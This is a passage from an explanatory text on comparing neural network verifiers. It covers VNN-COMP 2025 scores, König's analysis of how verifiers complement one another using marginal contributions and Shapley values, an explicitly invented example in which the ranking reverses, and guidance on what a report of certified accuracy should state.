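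The 2025 scores show how much a few benchmarks can matter. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, SoundnessBench and one on networks for computer systems. With the tolerance, α,β-CROWN beat NeuralSAT by 240 points over all 16, but without these four it would have led by only 21, 1,200 to 1,179. This doesn't prove bias, because the other 12 benchmarks were easy for both tools and could hardly separate them.

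ReluSplitter, a benchmark from the NeuralSAT team, makes networks harder to verify without changing the functions they compute. It rewrites each network so that stable neurons become unstable, which gives verifiers more cases to consider but leaves the true answer for every property unchanged. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of these instances, PyRAT 35.0% and nnenum 10.9%. The original problems included the aircraft benchmark, which nnenum solves completely, but others were harder even before the rewriting.

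### Do verifiers dominate or complement one another?

A total score does not show whether the tools solve the same instances. König (2025) examines this in "Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification", a chapter of *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*. The study used 79 networks from earlier papers, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10. Of these, 64 had ordinary training or training on PGD attacks, and the rest had various kinds of certified training. König tested 100 images per network with eight complete verifiers, five that run on CPUs and three that use GPUs. Each ran with its default settings for up to an hour per image. The experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

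König compares the tools by the number of instances each solves, its marginal contribution, and its Shapley value. A tool's marginal contribution is the number of instances it solves that no other tool in the group does. Its Shapley value is the average number of instances it adds across every order in which the tools could join the group. For example, suppose tool A solves instances 1 and 2, and tool B solves 2 and 3. Each has a marginal contribution of 1. A adds two instances if it joins first and one if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 1.5.

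No tool solved the most instances on both datasets. At radius 0.012, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 of the 2,500 instances for MNIST ReLU networks, MN-BaB solved 2,103, and BaDNB, a verifier from the OVAL framework, solved 1,188. On CIFAR-10, BaDNB led with 2,332, ahead of α,β-CROWN with 1,828 and MN-BaB with 1,639. Although α,β-CROWN solved the most MNIST instances, its marginal contribution there was zero, because at least one of the other two tools also solved each of those instances.

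The tools' ranking also changed with the radius. König repeated the tests at eight other radii between 0.004 and 0.04. Among the CPU-based tools, Marabou was far behind on MNIST at small radii but competitive at large ones. Over all nine radii, it solved the third-highest number of instances but had the largest marginal contribution, solving 784 instances that no other CPU-based tool solved.

Some of this variety comes from software support rather than the methods. BaDNB failed on many MNIST networks because it could not handle their structure or stopped for unexplained reasons. The other two tools returned undefined errors on some CIFAR-10 instances. Such failures matter as much as timeouts to someone who wants to use a tool as it is, but they are weak evidence of which method is more precise.

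The practical gain from combining tools was modest. König simulated running Neurify and VeriNet, the two best CPU-based tools on CIFAR-10, for half an hour each. Together they solved 963 instances, compared with 915 for Neurify alone in an hour. On MNIST, using the best pair raised the total from 1,799 to 1,817.

Counting proofs separately changes the ranking much more. In one comparison, König cut the time for the graphics-card tools to about 77 seconds, so that every tool had the same budget in rental costs. The results for CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs were:

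| Verifier | Instances solved | Of these, proofs of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 2,217 | 86 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,819 | 61 |
| MN-BaB | 1,622 | 16 |
| Neurify | 915 | 20 |
| VeriNet | 841 | 20 |
| Marabou | 400 | 6 |
| BaBSB | 307 | 0 |
| nnenum | 76 | 26 |

Most of these instances have counterexamples, so the first column mainly measures how well a tool finds them. nnenum comes last in that column and MN-BaB third. But nnenum proved robustness for more images than MN-BaB did, and certified accuracy counts only proofs.

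The same problem affects VNN-COMP. On the CORA benchmark in 2025, nnenum proved 19 properties, close to α,β-CROWN's 22. But nnenum found only 4 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 131, so nnenum scored 15 out of 100.

König also reanalysed the 2022 competition and found a clearer winner. Among the tools that run on graphics cards, α,β-CROWN solved nearly every instance that the others solved, and some that they didn't. Marabou still complemented it on convolutional networks, solving 36 instances that no other tool did, though it solved only 122 in total to α,β-CROWN's 312. König attributes the difference between the two analyses mainly to the networks, since the competition had only 17 for image robustness. Tuning may also have contributed, because the competition's entrants adapt their tools to the benchmarks, whereas König used the default settings.

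A single ranking therefore helps users choose which tool to try first, but a low rank is a poor reason to rule a tool out. Organisers could make their results more informative by publishing marginal contributions and separate totals for proofs and counterexamples. They already have the verdicts needed to compute both.

### An invented example

All numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a tool called Quick computes bounds once and stops, while a tool called Thorough uses branch and bound. Neither ever gives a wrong verdict. They solve these shares of instances from two networks:

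| Network | Quick, any time limit | Thorough, 100 seconds | Thorough, 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval-trained | 95% | 70% | 95% |
| Trained on attacks | 5% | 20% | 40% |

A benchmark with 100 instances can then produce either winner:

| Interval-trained instances | Attack-trained instances | Time limit | Quick solves | Thorough solves | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 100 s | 76 + 1 = 77 | 56 + 4 = 60 | Quick |
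| 80 | 20 | 1,000 s | 76 + 1 = 77 | 76 + 8 = 84 | Thorough |
| 20 | 80 | 100 s | 19 + 4 = 23 | 14 + 16 = 30 | Thorough |

Changing either the time limit or the mix of networks reverses the order, although the tools stay the same.

Grouping the instances differently can also reverse the ranking. If the two networks in the first row are treated as separate benchmarks under VNN-COMP's scoring, Quick gets 100 on the interval-trained network and Thorough gets 73.7 (56/76 of 100). On the other network, Thorough gets 100 and Quick gets 25 (1/4 of 100). Thorough now wins by 173.7 to 125 despite solving 17 fewer instances, because its lead of three instances on the hard network adds more to its score than Quick's lead of 20 on the easy one adds to Quick's.

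### What a report of certified accuracy should state

Certified accuracy is itself a score from one tool under one set of conditions, so a reader needs to know those conditions. The share of undecided images is especially important. For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image on six networks and all 10,000 test images for each. About 5% of the 60,000 attempts timed out. Two of the networks, both for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, gave these results:

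| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Certified | Timed out | Possible range of robust images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The last column adds the timeouts to the certified images, assuming that the network classifies all of the timed-out images correctly. CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six percentage points higher, but the ranges overlap, so the wider network may be more robust. Readers would miss this possibility if a report gave only certified accuracy.

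The other details matter for reasons that earlier experiments make clear:

| What to state | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|
| Verifier, version and settings | Marabou's 2023 version gave false certificates on planted counterexamples; its 2024 version gave none. |
| Time limit and hardware | A complete verifier can run out of time on images that an incomplete one certifies. |
| Arithmetic that the proof covers | Allowing for 32-bit rounding can remove most of a network's certificates. |
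| Number and choice of images | CTBENCH's figure of about 0% for attack-trained networks came from ten images per network. |
| Radius and the scale it applies to | A radius of 2/255 on rescaled pixels can allow a much smaller change than on the original ones. |

Comparisons between training methods should also use the same verifier and time limit for every network, or at least run a second verifier on a sample of the images. If the two verifiers produce different rankings of the methods, the comparison should include both results.

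For CNN-7, a full statement could read: "We tested all 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at radius 2/255 on the original pixel scale. α,β-CROWN (version, settings) ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image on (hardware). It certified 66.04% of the images, found counterexamples for 10.92% and left 6.58% undecided. The network misclassified the other 16.46%. The proofs assume real-number arithmetic."
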